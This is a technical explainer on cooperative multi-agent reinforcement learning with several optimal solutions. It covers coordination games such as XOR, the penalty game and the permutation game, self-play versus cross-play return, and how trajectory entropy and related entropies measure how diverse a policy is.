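# Trajectory entropy and policy diversity in cooperative games with several optimal solutions

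## What does it mean for a cooperative game to have several best solutions?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In this field, a game is cooperative if all agents receive the same reward. The agents therefore share a single aim, the highest possible total reward, and in many games they can reach it in more than one way. For example, drivers can all keep to the left or all keep to the right. Both rules work equally well, but if each driver picks a side at random, the result is worse than under either rule.

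At each step of a game, each agent receives an observation, which is the information it gets about the current state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the team receives a reward. An agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has observed so far. A joint policy assigns a probability to each joint action, which is a combination of all the agents' actions. An episode is one run of the game, and its trajectory is the full sequence of states and joint actions. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode, often with later rewards counting for less.

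A mode is one of the distinct joint behaviours that solve the game, and an optimal mode reaches the highest possible return. A trained team's convention is the mode it has settled on. Because both the environment and the policies involve chance, a joint policy produces a distribution over trajectories. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses the entropy of that distribution to measure how diverse the policy is.

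### The formal setting

The usual model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. "Partially observable" means that an agent may see less than the whole state, and "decentralised" that each agent acts on its own observations. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write the model in one line:

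⟨N, S, {Aⁱ}, P, {Oⁱ}, Ω, μ₀, R, γ⟩

Here N is the number of agents, S is the set of states, and Aⁱ and Oⁱ are the actions and observations of agent i. P gives the probabilities of moving from state to state, Ω produces the observations, and μ₀ is the distribution of starting states. R is the reward function that all agents share, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Agent i's policy πⁱ maps its local history, the list of its past observations and actions, to a distribution over its next action. The joint policy is π = (π¹, …, πᴺ), and its expected return is J(π).

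A joint policy of this form is a product policy, meaning that each agent draws its action independently, given its own history. Papers differ in which parts of an episode they record. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) defines a history that includes every agent's observations and the rewards, whereas a trajectory in the narrower sense has only states and joint actions.

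### The XOR game

The smallest cooperative game with two best solutions has two agents, who each choose one of two actions, once. The team earns 1 if the agents choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Fu and colleagues call this the XOR game, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
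|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | 1 | 0 |

The optimal modes are (1, 2) and (2, 1), where the first number is agent 1's action. If agent 1 follows (1, 2) while agent 2 follows (2, 1), both play action 1 and the team earns 0. If they swap modes, both play action 2 and the team again earns 0. The team fails in both cases because the agents follow different modes, even though each mode is optimal.

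The agents cannot guarantee the best reward by randomizing independently. If agent 1 plays action 1 with probability p and agent 2 independently plays action 1 with probability q, their expected reward is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This equals 1 only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. If each agent tosses a fair coin, the expected reward is ½.

Several optima can also arise in games where agents know different things. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a one-step rescue problem. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8. The team scores 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one, and takes a penalty if they split up. With a penalty of 2, the best plan is for each rescuer to follow the signal, which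 scores 5.36 on average. With a penalty of 20, that plan averages −0.4, and the team does better to ignore the signals and always enter one fixed door, for an average of 0. Either door works equally well, so the larger penalty gives the game two best solutions instead of one. If one rescuer always goes left and the other always goes right, the team loses 20 every time.

### Equilibrium and optimum

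An agent's policy is a best response if the agent could not get a higher return by switching policies while the other agents keep theirs. A joint policy in which every agent plays a best response is a Nash equilibrium, the standard game-theoretic notion of a stable joint policy.

In a cooperative game, no agent can increase its reward by changing only its own part of an optimal joint policy. All agents receive the same reward, so a change that increased one agent's reward would increase the whole team's, and the original joint policy would not have been optimal.

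An equilibrium need not be optimal, because it only rules out improvement by one agent alone, and some improvements need two agents to change at the same time. In the XOR game, for example, if agent 2 chooses its action by tossing a fair coin, agent 1 gets an expected return of ½ whatever it does, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Two agents that both toss coins are therefore in equilibrium with half the best return.

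*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) describes the penalty game, in which two agents have three actions each and the penalty k is zero or negative.

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays 3** | k | 0 | 10 |

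This game has three equilibria in which neither agent randomises. Two of them, (1, 1) and (3, 3), give a reward of 10 and are optimal. The third, (2, 2), gives a reward of 2, and it is an equilibrium because the reward falls to 0 if only one agent switches action. Garrido-Merchán shows that the gap between a poor equilibrium and the optimum can be arbitrarily large, using a two-action game in which one equilibrium gives 0 and the other gives K, for any positive K.

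The penalty game also shows why learners may end up in the poor equilibrium. Early in training, a partner behaves roughly at random. Against a partner who plays each action a third of the time, action 1 earns (10 + k)/3 on average and action 2 earns 2/3, so action 1 looks better only if k is above −8. With k = −100, action 1 averages −30. Claus and Boutilier found that agents in that position almost always settle on (2, 2), and that the chance of reaching an optimal equilibrium rises as k approaches 0. The game remains a test problem for newer methods. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) includes it with k from −100 to 0, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses it.

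Agents face two separate difficulties in this table. They must avoid the equilibrium worth 2, and they must both choose the same equilibrium worth 10. The second difficulty remains even if both agents know the whole table and want only a payoff of 10, because the team earns k if one aims for (1, 1) and the other for (3, 3).

### One controller or several agents

The second difficulty disappears if a single controller chooses for everyone. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) presents the multiagent Markov decision process, a model of cooperative decision-making in which all agents see the full state. A central controller can treat each combination of the agents' actions as one action. This turns the problem into an ordinary decision problem with one decision-maker, which always has an optimal policy that needs no randomness. If two joint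 actions tie for best, the controller can take either.

When agents choose separately, a tie between the best solutions can keep them from coordinating. Both agents in the XOR game can know the payoff table, compute that the best return is 1, and still have no reason to choose action 1 over action 2. Each needs to know the other's choice, and they cannot learn this by studying the game further. Garrido-Merchán states formally that treating the team as a central controller preserves the best achievable value but does not give the agents a rule for choosing their own parts of the same optimum.

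A central controller is not always available either. Agents often cannot see the full state while they act, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions.

Claus and Boutilier list several ways for agents to settle on the same solution. The agents can communicate, a designer can impose a rule, or the agents can learn to coordinate by playing together repeatedly. They tested learning on a game with two equally good joint actions, using agents that each learned as if the other did not exist. The pairs coordinated quickly, and each solution came up in about half of the 100 trials.

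### Learning by policy gradient

Much of the later work on cooperative games trains agents by policy gradient. Each agent's policy is a function, usually a neural network, with adjustable numbers θ. The team plays a batch of episodes, and the training program then shifts θ so that the actions in high-return episodes become more probable. If G(τ) is the return of trajectory τ, and hₜⁱ and aₜⁱ are agent i's history and action at step t, the direction of the shift is an estimate of

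∇J(θ) = E[ G(τ) · Σₜ Σᵢ ∇ log πⁱ(aₜⁱ | hₜⁱ) ]

Many versions add a critic, a second function that estimates the expected return, so that an action gains probability only if it did better than expected. With or without a critic, the method follows the slope at the current policy, and learning can stop at a point that no small change improves. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in the climbing game, also by Claus and Boutilier, where the best joint action gives a reward of 11 and failed attempts at it give −30 or 0. In 50 runs per method, agents with separate critics and agents with a central critic both converged to an inferior joint action. In the XOR game, policy gradient can reach an optimum if the agents have separate policies, but which of the two it reaches depends heavily on the starting values of θ.

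### Self-play and cross-play return

Two teams can therefore train on the same game by the same method, both reach the highest return, and hold different conventions. Their scores give no sign of the difference until somebody mixes the teams. Self-play return is the return of a team whose members trained together, which is simply J(π). Cross-play return is the return of a team assembled from separately trained teams. For two-agent teams π and ρ, Wolski and colleagues average over the two ways of mixing them:

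XP(π, ρ) = ½ [ J(π¹, ρ²) + J(ρ¹, π²) ]

If XOR team A has learned (1, 2) and XOR team B has learned (2, 1), each team has a return of 1 in self-play. Pairing agent 1 of team A with agent 2 of team B gives (1, 1), and pairing agent 1 of team B with agent 2 of team A gives (2, 2). Both pairings have a return of 0, so the cross-play return is ½(0 + 0) = 0.

| | Agent 2 from team A | Agent 2 from team B |
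|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 from team A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 from team B** | 0 | 1 |

With more teams, the table grows. The average of its diagonal is the training method's self-play score, and the average of the other cells is its cross-play score. A large gap between the two means that the method produces agents that rely on arbitrary conventions. However, the cross-play score can average very different returns. If eight XOR teams split evenly between the two conventions, each team meets three others that share its convention and four that do not. The mean cross-play return is then 3/7, or about 0.43, although every pair earns either 0 or 1. Somebody who trained only two teams would report either perfect compatibility or none. Wolski and colleagues see similar clusters in a much larger game and warn that a study needs enough training runs to capture them.

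In most studies, "separately trained" agents come from the same program, run several times with only the seed changed. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random initialisation and sampling. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this understates how much trouble agents from independently written programs would have coordinating. They built 11 working implementations of one training method and ran each with 8 seeds on a coordination benchmark based on the game Yokai. The average cross-play score was 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 between implementations, so changing the seed was about as severe a test as changing the implementation, at least for that method and game.

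Some papers define self-play differently, as a policy paired with a copy of itself. In the XOR game, two copies that play action 1 with the same probability p earn 2p(1 − p) on average, which is never more than ½. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes the usual fix, which is to assign the agents to roles at random and let the policy depend on the role. A single policy can then play 1 in the first role and 2 in the second, so two copies of it earn 1.

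The pattern in the XOR table is common in larger games. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Expected Return Symmetries* that self-play often yields arbitrary conventions that work only among agents who trained together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) show this with a ten-lever game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each choose a lever without consulting, and score only if they choose the same one. A match scores 1 on any of nine levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Teams trained in self-play learned to score the full 1 together but failed entirely with partners from other runs. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine best levers at random score about 0.11 on average. The tenth lever is slightly worse, but it is the only one that strangers can tell apart from the others. A team that trains only for its own score has no reason to choose it.

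## Why would anyone want a policy that covers more than one best solution?

If the game and the agents stay the same, a team doesn't need a policy that covers more than one best solution to get the highest average return. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves that every Dec-POMDP with finitely many steps, states, actions and observations has at least one optimal joint policy that is deterministic, meaning that each agent's observations so far determine its next action. In the XOR game, always playing (1, 2) is one such policy. It earns 1 every time, and a team that also learns (2, 1) cannot earn more.

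### Why one solution is enough for the average

An agent that randomises independently of the others in effect draws one complete plan before the episode starts, where a plan lists an action for every history the agent might see. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the team's expected return is a weighted average over that agent's plans:

J = Σₖ wₖ · J(plan k, the other agents' policies)

Here wₖ is the probability of drawing plan k. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the agent can switch to its best plan without lowering the return. If each agent does this in turn, the team ends up with a deterministic joint policy at least as good as the one it started with. There are finitely many deterministic joint policies, so the best of them is optimal.

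A shared random signal does not change the conclusion. If all agents see the same coin flip and use it to choose between two optimal modes, their expected return is the same as if they always used one mode. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, prove this for agents that all see the full state and history. At the last step, the expected return is linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so some single joint action does at least as well as any mixture. With that action fixed, the same argument applies to the step before, and so on back to the start. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the whole trajectory.

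A mixture can increase the return, however, when agents have too little memory. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes a game with two states that look identical to both agents. In one state the team earns R if both agents play A, and in the other it earns R if both play B. Success moves the game to the other state, and every other joint action earns −R. Without memory, agents that toss separate coins average −R/2 per step, and no other independent policy does better from both states. A shared coin that selects either "both A" or "both B" raises the average to 0. But if each agent can remember whether it played A or B last time, the team can alternate and earn R at every step. The paper proves that enough extra memory can always replace the shared coin.

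### A blocked route

The case against coverage considers the average return in a known game. Suppose instead that two robots must carry a load together along route A or route B, and score 1 if they get through. A landslide has closed one of the routes, each with probability ½, and the robots cannot see which.

| Policy | A closed | B closed | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always A** | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
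| **A or B by a shared coin** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

If the team takes route A with probability p, its average chance of success is ½ for every p, but its worst-case chance is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest at p = ½. Choosing the route with a fair coin ensures that neither landslide stops the team every time, although it doesn't make any single trip safer. The robots have to share one coin, because with separate coins they meet on the open route only a quarter of the time.

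The worst case matters if nobody knows how likely each closure is, or if an opponent can study the policy before choosing which route to close. Otherwise, covering both routes can lower the success rate. If the landslide closes A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9, a team that always takes A succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a team that tosses a coin.

If the robots get a second attempt with the same route still closed, a team that knows only route A still succeeds with probability ½. A team that tosses a new coin for each attempt succeeds with probability ¾, and a team that tries the other route after a failure always succeeds. This does not contradict the theorem, because "A first, then B" is a deterministic policy. However, a team will learn that policy only if it encounters closed routes in training. If both routes were always open in training, the team could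 get a perfect score with A alone and never learn B.

A policy that covers more than one best solution can improve the team's worst case or give the team another solution to switch to. The usual reasons for wanting such a policy depend on one of these two benefits.

### Changes in the environment

*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested switching on single simulated robots. Its method, structured maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, trains one network to act as five policies. At the start of each episode, the program draws a number z from 1 to 5 and feeds it to the network throughout. A second network, the discriminator, predicts z from the states the robot visits. The robot receives a bonus of log q(z | s) − log p(z), where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct z in state s and p(z) is ⅕. The bonus is positive when the discriminator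 does better than chance, so the five policies learn to visit different states. A policy receives the bonus only when its return is close to the best that an ordinary agent achieved, which discourages behaviour that is different but useless.

The researchers trained every policy in one unchanged environment, then added an obstacle, pushed on a joint for a few steps, or switched off some motors. They ran each of the five policies for one episode in the changed environment, kept the one with the highest return, and measured it over five more episodes. Across three robots, three kinds of change and three seeds, this method did at least as well as a single ordinary policy and five ordinary policies trained without the diversity bonus. The comparison with five ordinary policies is more informative, because those also had five chances to find something that worked.

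The results from one seed show how much the choice affected returns. The robot had to run to a goal, and returns closer to zero are better.

| Force on the joint | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (training)** | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 |
| **300** | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1238.7 | −424.1 |
| **500** | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1196.3 | −669.5 |

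Policy 5 was the best in training but only fourth when pushed with a force of 300, while policy 3, the worst in training, was by far the best at 500. Keeping only the best policy from training would have discarded the ones that coped best with the push. With obstacles, however, policy 5 stayed the best at every height tested, so the other four added nothing.

Kumar and colleagues also define which changes their method should handle. The best policy for the changed environment must have been nearly optimal in the original one and must produce the same trajectories in both. Taking a second open route meets these conditions, but behaviour that would have scored badly in training does not. The method's advantage disappears under the largest disturbances.

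Trial episodes are not always possible, and then a single policy has to withstand the change by itself. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a worst-case guarantee for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. This older family of methods rewards an agent for the entropy of its actions, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over them. Write Jₑ(π; p, r) for the expected total reward plus the expected total action entropy of policy π, when p gives the probabilities of the next state and r is the reward. For episodes of T steps and positive rewards, the theorem states that

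min over p̃ of Jₑ(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp( Jₑ(π; p, r̄) + log T )

The minimum is over every changed environment p̃ within a certain distance of the training environment p. When the actions are discrete, that limit is at least the policy's total expected action entropy over an episode, so the guarantee for a more random policy covers a wider range of changes.

The guarantee comes with an awkward condition, which is that the reward on the right-hand side is a different one:

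r̄ = (1/T) log r + the entropy of the next state, given the current state and action

The logarithm makes steps with very little reward count heavily, so r̄ is a pessimistic version of r. A developer who wants the guarantee for r has to train on r̄, and computing r̄ generally requires knowing how random the environment is. Eysenbach and Levine state that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. The theorem also concerns randomness at each step, and a policy can be random at each step without having learned a second route.

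In their experiments, though, the policy that took more varied paths was also more robust. They trained a simulated robot to put a peg in a hole, then searched for the shift of the hole that would hurt each policy most. The ordinary policy always took the same path, while the maximum-entropy policy used many. Both succeeded nearly every time after small shifts. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy solved the task, and beyond that neither did. In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy policy varied its actions little near penalised regions and more after passing them. An ordinary policy with equal noise added everywhere could get around a new obstacle, but it also entered the penalised regions.

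Both studies used single agents. In a team, every member has to switch at the same time and to the same alternative.

### Unfamiliar partners

An unfamiliar partner can rule out one of the best solutions, just as the landslide did. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the XOR game with a partner from another team, and the partner is equally likely to be one that always plays action 1 or one that always plays action 2. An agent that always plays action 1 earns either 0 or 10, for an average of 5. An agent that tosses a coin each round averages 5 against either partner. An agent that starts with action 1 and switches if the first round fails earns either 10 or 9, for an average of 9.5.

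An agent must know both conventions to adapt, but most of the gain comes from noticing the failure and responding to it. The gain also depends on the partner not switching too. If both agents start with action 1 and switch after every failure, their actions match in all ten rounds and they earn nothing. Researchers often try to teach agents to adapt by training them with a varied set of partners.

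### Exploration during training

A team may also need to try several solutions because it does not yet know which is best. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Balim and Li, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses any real number as its action. Action 0 earns 0. Actions near −0.5 and 0.5 earn about 0.2, and most actions in between earn less than 0. An action near −0.5 also has a chance of up to 0.5% of leading to a state worth 20,000, which adds about 10 to the action's expected return after discounting.

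They compared two kinds of policy under the same learning rule, which repeatedly raises the probability of actions with high estimated returns. One was Gaussian, as in many practical methods, so its action probabilities formed a single bell curve. The other could take any shape. Both began centred on 0. The Gaussian policy stayed there and became narrower, because a bell curve cannot put weight on both good regions without also covering the poor actions between them. The unrestricted policy developed peaks near −0.5 and 0.5, eventually found the valuable state, and then settled on −0.5.

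Zhang and colleagues proved that, from a typical starting point, the Gaussian learner has at most a 45% chance of reaching the valuable state. The proof assumes that the agent estimates returns accurately until it reaches that state. If n agents must all succeed at the same kind of task, the bound falls to 0.45ⁿ, which is about 20% for two agents and under 2% for five. In a simulation with two agents, the Gaussian team's return stayed near zero, while the unrestricted team's return came close to the optimum.

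The same study tested the idea on larger tasks using diffusion models, which generate an action by gradually removing noise and can represent action distributions with several peaks. Its method had the highest average return on seven of eight tasks, with three seeds each. Replacing the diffusion policies with Gaussian ones, with the rest of the method unchanged, lowered the return on one task from about 2 to about 0.65. Exploration lowered the diffusion agents' scores early in training on one of the combat tasks, where they started behind the competing methods and overtook them later.

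This is good evidence for covering more than one solution during learning, but it gives no reason to keep doing so afterwards. In the small example, the two peaks were never equally good, and the finished policy had only one. Other researchers randomise the rewards to get learners to try different solutions.

### A choice for users

Two solutions with the same return can differ in ways that matter to users. One route may be quieter, or one style of play may be easier for a human teammate to follow. Suppose half the users prefer route A and half prefer route B. A team that always takes A suits half of them. A team that chooses by coin toss does no better on average, because each user gets their preferred route only half the time, so the team can suit everybody only by letting each user choose.

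For this purpose, the user needs a way to select a solution, such as the number z in Kumar and colleagues' method, and all the agents have to receive the selection. A policy that sometimes produces each solution is not enough. If the designer already knows what a particular user prefers, including that preference in the reward is simpler, because it breaks the tie and the policy then needs only one solution.

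## What does the entropy of a policy's trajectories measure?

To compare how many solutions two policies cover, researchers need a number. Fu and colleagues use the entropy of the policy's trajectories:

H(π) = −E[ log p_π(τ) ]

Here τ is a trajectory, and p_π(τ) is the probability that a team following the joint policy π produces τ. The term −log p_π(τ) is 0 for a trajectory that always occurs and grows as the trajectory becomes rarer. E is the average over the trajectories that the team produces, so common trajectories count for more. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and dividing by log 2 ≈ 0.69 converts nats to bits.

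An XOR team that always plays (1, 2) has an entropy of 0. If the team chooses between (1, 2) and (2, 1) by flipping a shared coin, each trajectory has probability ½, and the entropy is log 2, or one bit.

The formula for trajectory entropy does not include the reward. If two agents in the XOR game toss separate coins, they produce all four joint actions equally often, which gives an entropy of log 4 ≈ 1.39. That is twice the entropy of the team that shares a coin, even though the agents with separate coins fail half the time. Trajectory entropy is therefore informative about coverage of the best solutions only when the return is also high.

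The entropy also depends on what the trajectory records. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that repeat a task, with trajectories such as "search, read, answer". Two runs with the same steps count as the same trajectory, even if they search for different words.

### Three sources of randomness

If all agents see the state, the probability of a trajectory is a product of three kinds of factor:

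p_π(τ) = μ₀(s₁) · Πₜ π(aₜ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ) · Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here aₜ is the joint action at step t, and μ₀ and P are the game's starting and transition probabilities, as before. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging gives the chain rule for entropy:

H(π) = H(s₁) + Σₜ H(aₜ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ) + Σₜ H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

H(x | y) is the average entropy of x that remains once y is known. The starting state, the agents' choices and the environment each contribute one part of the trajectory's total entropy.

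Only the agents' part measures how much the policy randomises, because μ₀ and P belong to the game. The policy can still affect the environment's part by choosing actions with more or less predictable outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the agents' part the causal entropy, because at each step it conditions only on what has happened so far. Conditioning on the whole sequence of states would hide the policy's randomness. If an agent tosses a coin to go left or right, the next state shows which way it went, so the choice would seem to have no entropy.

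Suppose one action always leads to the same state, while a noisy action leads to any of eight states with equal probability. An agent that always takes the noisy action has a trajectory entropy of log 8 ≈ 2.08, although it never varies its behaviour. The agent maximises trajectory entropy by taking the noisy action with probability 8/9, which makes all nine trajectories equally likely. Gleave and Toyer warn that maximising trajectory entropy favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, and they recommend causal entropy for random environments. The two entropies are equal if the environment is deterministic and the starting state is fixed.

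Private observations complicate the split. In the rescue problem described earlier, each rescuer may follow a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8. The victim's door contributes log 2 to the entropy. Given the door, each rescuer's choice adds about 0.50 nats, so the agents' part is about 1.00 nats, even though both rescuers follow a fixed rule. If the trajectory also records the signals, that 1.00 counts as randomness in the observations, and the agents' part is 0.

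A shared coin raises the same issue. If the record includes the coin flip in the starting state, an XOR team that uses the flip to choose its actions has zero causal entropy, even though it plays both solutions. Two policies can be meaningfully compared only if their records contain the same variables.

### Counting solutions in the permutation game

Fu and colleagues extend the XOR game to n agents and call the result the permutation game. Each agent picks one number from 1 to n, and the team earns 1 only if all the numbers differ. The solutions are the orderings of the n numbers, so there are n! of them. A policy that plays each solution with probability 1/n! has entropy log n!.

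With four agents, there are 4⁴ = 256 joint actions, of which 24 are solutions. The uniform policy over the solutions has an entropy of log 24 ≈ 3.18 nats.

| Agents | Joint actions | Solutions | Entropy of the uniform policy over solutions | Return of fully random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 4 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| **3** | 27 | 6 | 1.79 | 0.22 |
| **4** | 256 | 24 | 3.18 | 0.09 |
| **5** | 3,125 | 120 | 4.79 | 0.04 |

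A policy that always succeeds has an entropy of at most log n!, because a distribution over K outcomes has an entropy of at most log K. Fully random play by four agents has a higher entropy, log 256 ≈ 5.55, but over 90% of its joint actions fail.

The chain rule also applies across agents. If four agents choose in order, and each picks evenly among the numbers still free, the first contributes log 4 to the entropy, the second log 3, the third log 2, and the last zero, since only one number is left. The sum is log 24. With n agents, agent i picks each free number with probability 1/(n − i + 1). Fu and colleagues print this as 1/(n − i), which is undefined for the last agent, but their total of log n! is correct.

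The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is a policy's effective number of trajectories, meaning the number of equally likely trajectories that would have the same entropy. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over K trajectories has exp(H) = K, so the uniform policy in the four-agent game has an effective number of 24. An XOR team that plays one solution 90% of the time and the other 10% has an entropy of 0.33 and an effective number of 1.38.

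One team can have a lower effective number than another and still use more solutions. Suppose a four-agent team plays one solution half the time and divides the rest evenly among the other 23. Its effective number is about 9.6. A team that plays ten solutions equally often and never uses the remaining 14 scores 10. Checking whether a particular solution is missing therefore requires looking at the separate probabilities.

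The effective number of trajectories also includes failed ones, and it counts trivial variations of one strategy separately. If a team picks with equal chance among K policies that never produce the same trajectory, its trajectory entropy is log K higher than the policies' average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how varied a population is, is based on the same identity.

### Rewarding entropy as well as return

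Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives a team a reason to use several best solutions, because it adds entropy to the objective. Suppose that the starting state is fixed, the environment is deterministic, and a central controller can give the possible trajectories any probabilities p(τ) it likes. It maximises

F(p) = Σ p(τ) R(τ) + α H(p)

where the sum runs over trajectories, R(τ) is the total reward of τ, and the coefficient α sets how much entropy is worth. To find the best p, define

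p*(τ) = exp(R(τ)/α) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(R(τ)/α)

Rearranging gives R(τ) = α log p*(τ) + α log Z. Putting this into the objective gives

F(p) = α log Z − α Σ p(τ) log( p(τ) / p*(τ) )

The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from p*, which is never negative and equals 0 only if the two distributions are the same. The controller therefore does best by choosing p*.

Under p*, trajectories with the same return have the same probability. If one trajectory's return is higher than another's by ΔR, it is exp(ΔR/α) times as likely. A solution that the controller can carry out in more ways gets more total probability, because each way is a separate trajectory.

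A controller that picks one action at a time can produce this distribution too, as *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) proves for α = 1. Let V(s) be the highest value of return plus α times entropy that the controller can obtain from state s onwards. The best policy takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp( [ r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s) ] / α )

where s′ is the next state. Multiplying these probabilities along an episode cancels every V except the one at the start, which leaves exp( [R(τ) − V(s₁)] / α ). Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the same distribution and notes that the solution approaches that of ordinary reinforcement learning as α approaches 0.

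In the XOR game with α = 0.25, each successful joint action has weight exp(1/0.25) = e⁴ ≈ 54.6, and each failure has weight 1. The weights sum to Z ≈ 111.2. The controller plays (1, 2) and (2, 1) with probability 0.491 each, and (1, 1) and (2, 2) with probability 0.009 each. Its return is about 0.982.

| Controller's policy | Return | Entropy | Return + 0.25 × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always (1, 2)** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
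| **Both solutions equally, no failures** | 1 | 0.69 | 1.173 |
| **The exponential distribution p\*** | 0.982 | 0.78 | 1.178 |
| **All four joint actions equally** | 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.847 |

Most of the gain over using only one solution comes from using both. The controller also fails occasionally, because the first small amount of probability placed on failure raises the entropy term more than it lowers the return.

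This loss in return grows with the number of ways to fail. In the four-agent permutation game, 24 joint actions succeed and 232 fail, and the same α of 0.25 gives a return of only 0.85. Restoring the return to 0.982 requires lowering α to about 0.16. A coefficient that works well in a small game may therefore be too large when most joint actions fail.

If the environment is random, weighting trajectories by exp(R(τ)/α) also changes the probabilities of chance events, as if the agent could control them. Suppose α = 1 and a gamble returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Its expected return is 1, but under this weighting its value is log(0.1 · e¹⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 7.7, higher than that of a guaranteed return of 5. Levine corrects this by keeping the environment's probabilities fixed and adding an entropy bonus only for the agent's choices. An action's probability then depends on the expected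 value of what follows, and two trajectories with equal returns need not be equally likely.

The result is one random policy that contains several behaviours. In *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration*, Cohen, Yu and colleagues (2019) describe these behaviours as tangled together and propose a way to separate them into several policies, each selected by its own label. They show that a mixture of the separate policies comes close to the original, but do not state how large the remaining gap is.

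### Action entropy and state-visitation entropy

Trajectory entropy is different from action entropy, which is the entropy of the policy's choice in one state. The agents' part of the trajectory entropy is the sum of the action entropies over an episode, averaged over the states that the team visits. Action entropy at a single state, or averaged per step, can be very different from that sum. If a team chooses between two ten-step routes with a shared coin flip and then follows the chosen route to the end, its action entropy is log 2 at the first step and 0 at the other nine.

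Fu and colleagues report the entropy of policies at a single state in Bridge, a grid game in which two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions. One policy had an entropy of 0.74 and another 0.01. Both values describe the choice when the agents stand at opposite ends of the bridge and one has to wait. This is a sensible state to measure because the solutions diverge there, but the values do not measure the variety of whole episodes.

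Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, use the name "trajectory entropy" for a discounted sum of action entropies:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ H(π(· | sₜ)) ], with t starting at 0

This leaves out the randomness of the environment and gives less weight to later choices. With γ = 0.9, a coin toss between two routes counts for 0.69 at the first step but 0.27 at the tenth, although the team covers two routes in both cases.

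State-visitation entropy measures how evenly a team spreads its visits over the states. The table compares three policies for a team that enters room X or room Y together at each of two steps. It counts only visits to rooms.

| Team's policy | Trajectory entropy | Action entropy at each step | Visitation entropy, summed over steps | Visitation entropy, steps pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X, then Y, every time** | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
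| **One coin toss for the room, then stay** | 0.69 | 0.69 and 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| **A new coin toss at each step** | 1.39 | 0.69 and 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

The pooled version doesn't account for when each visit took place, so it equals log 2 for all three policies, even for the team that does exactly the same thing in every episode. Summing over steps reflects that team's lack of variety, but gives the same value for a team that commits to a room and one that tosses a new coin each time.

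Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, prove how the summed version relates to trajectory entropy. They count visits to combinations of state and action, and show that for episodes of T steps

trajectory entropy ≤ summed visitation entropy ≤ T × trajectory entropy

The difference between the first two quantities measures how strongly the steps of an episode depend on one another. The difference is large for a team that picks a solution at the start and keeps to it, so visitation entropy exaggerates the variety of a policy that covers several conventions.

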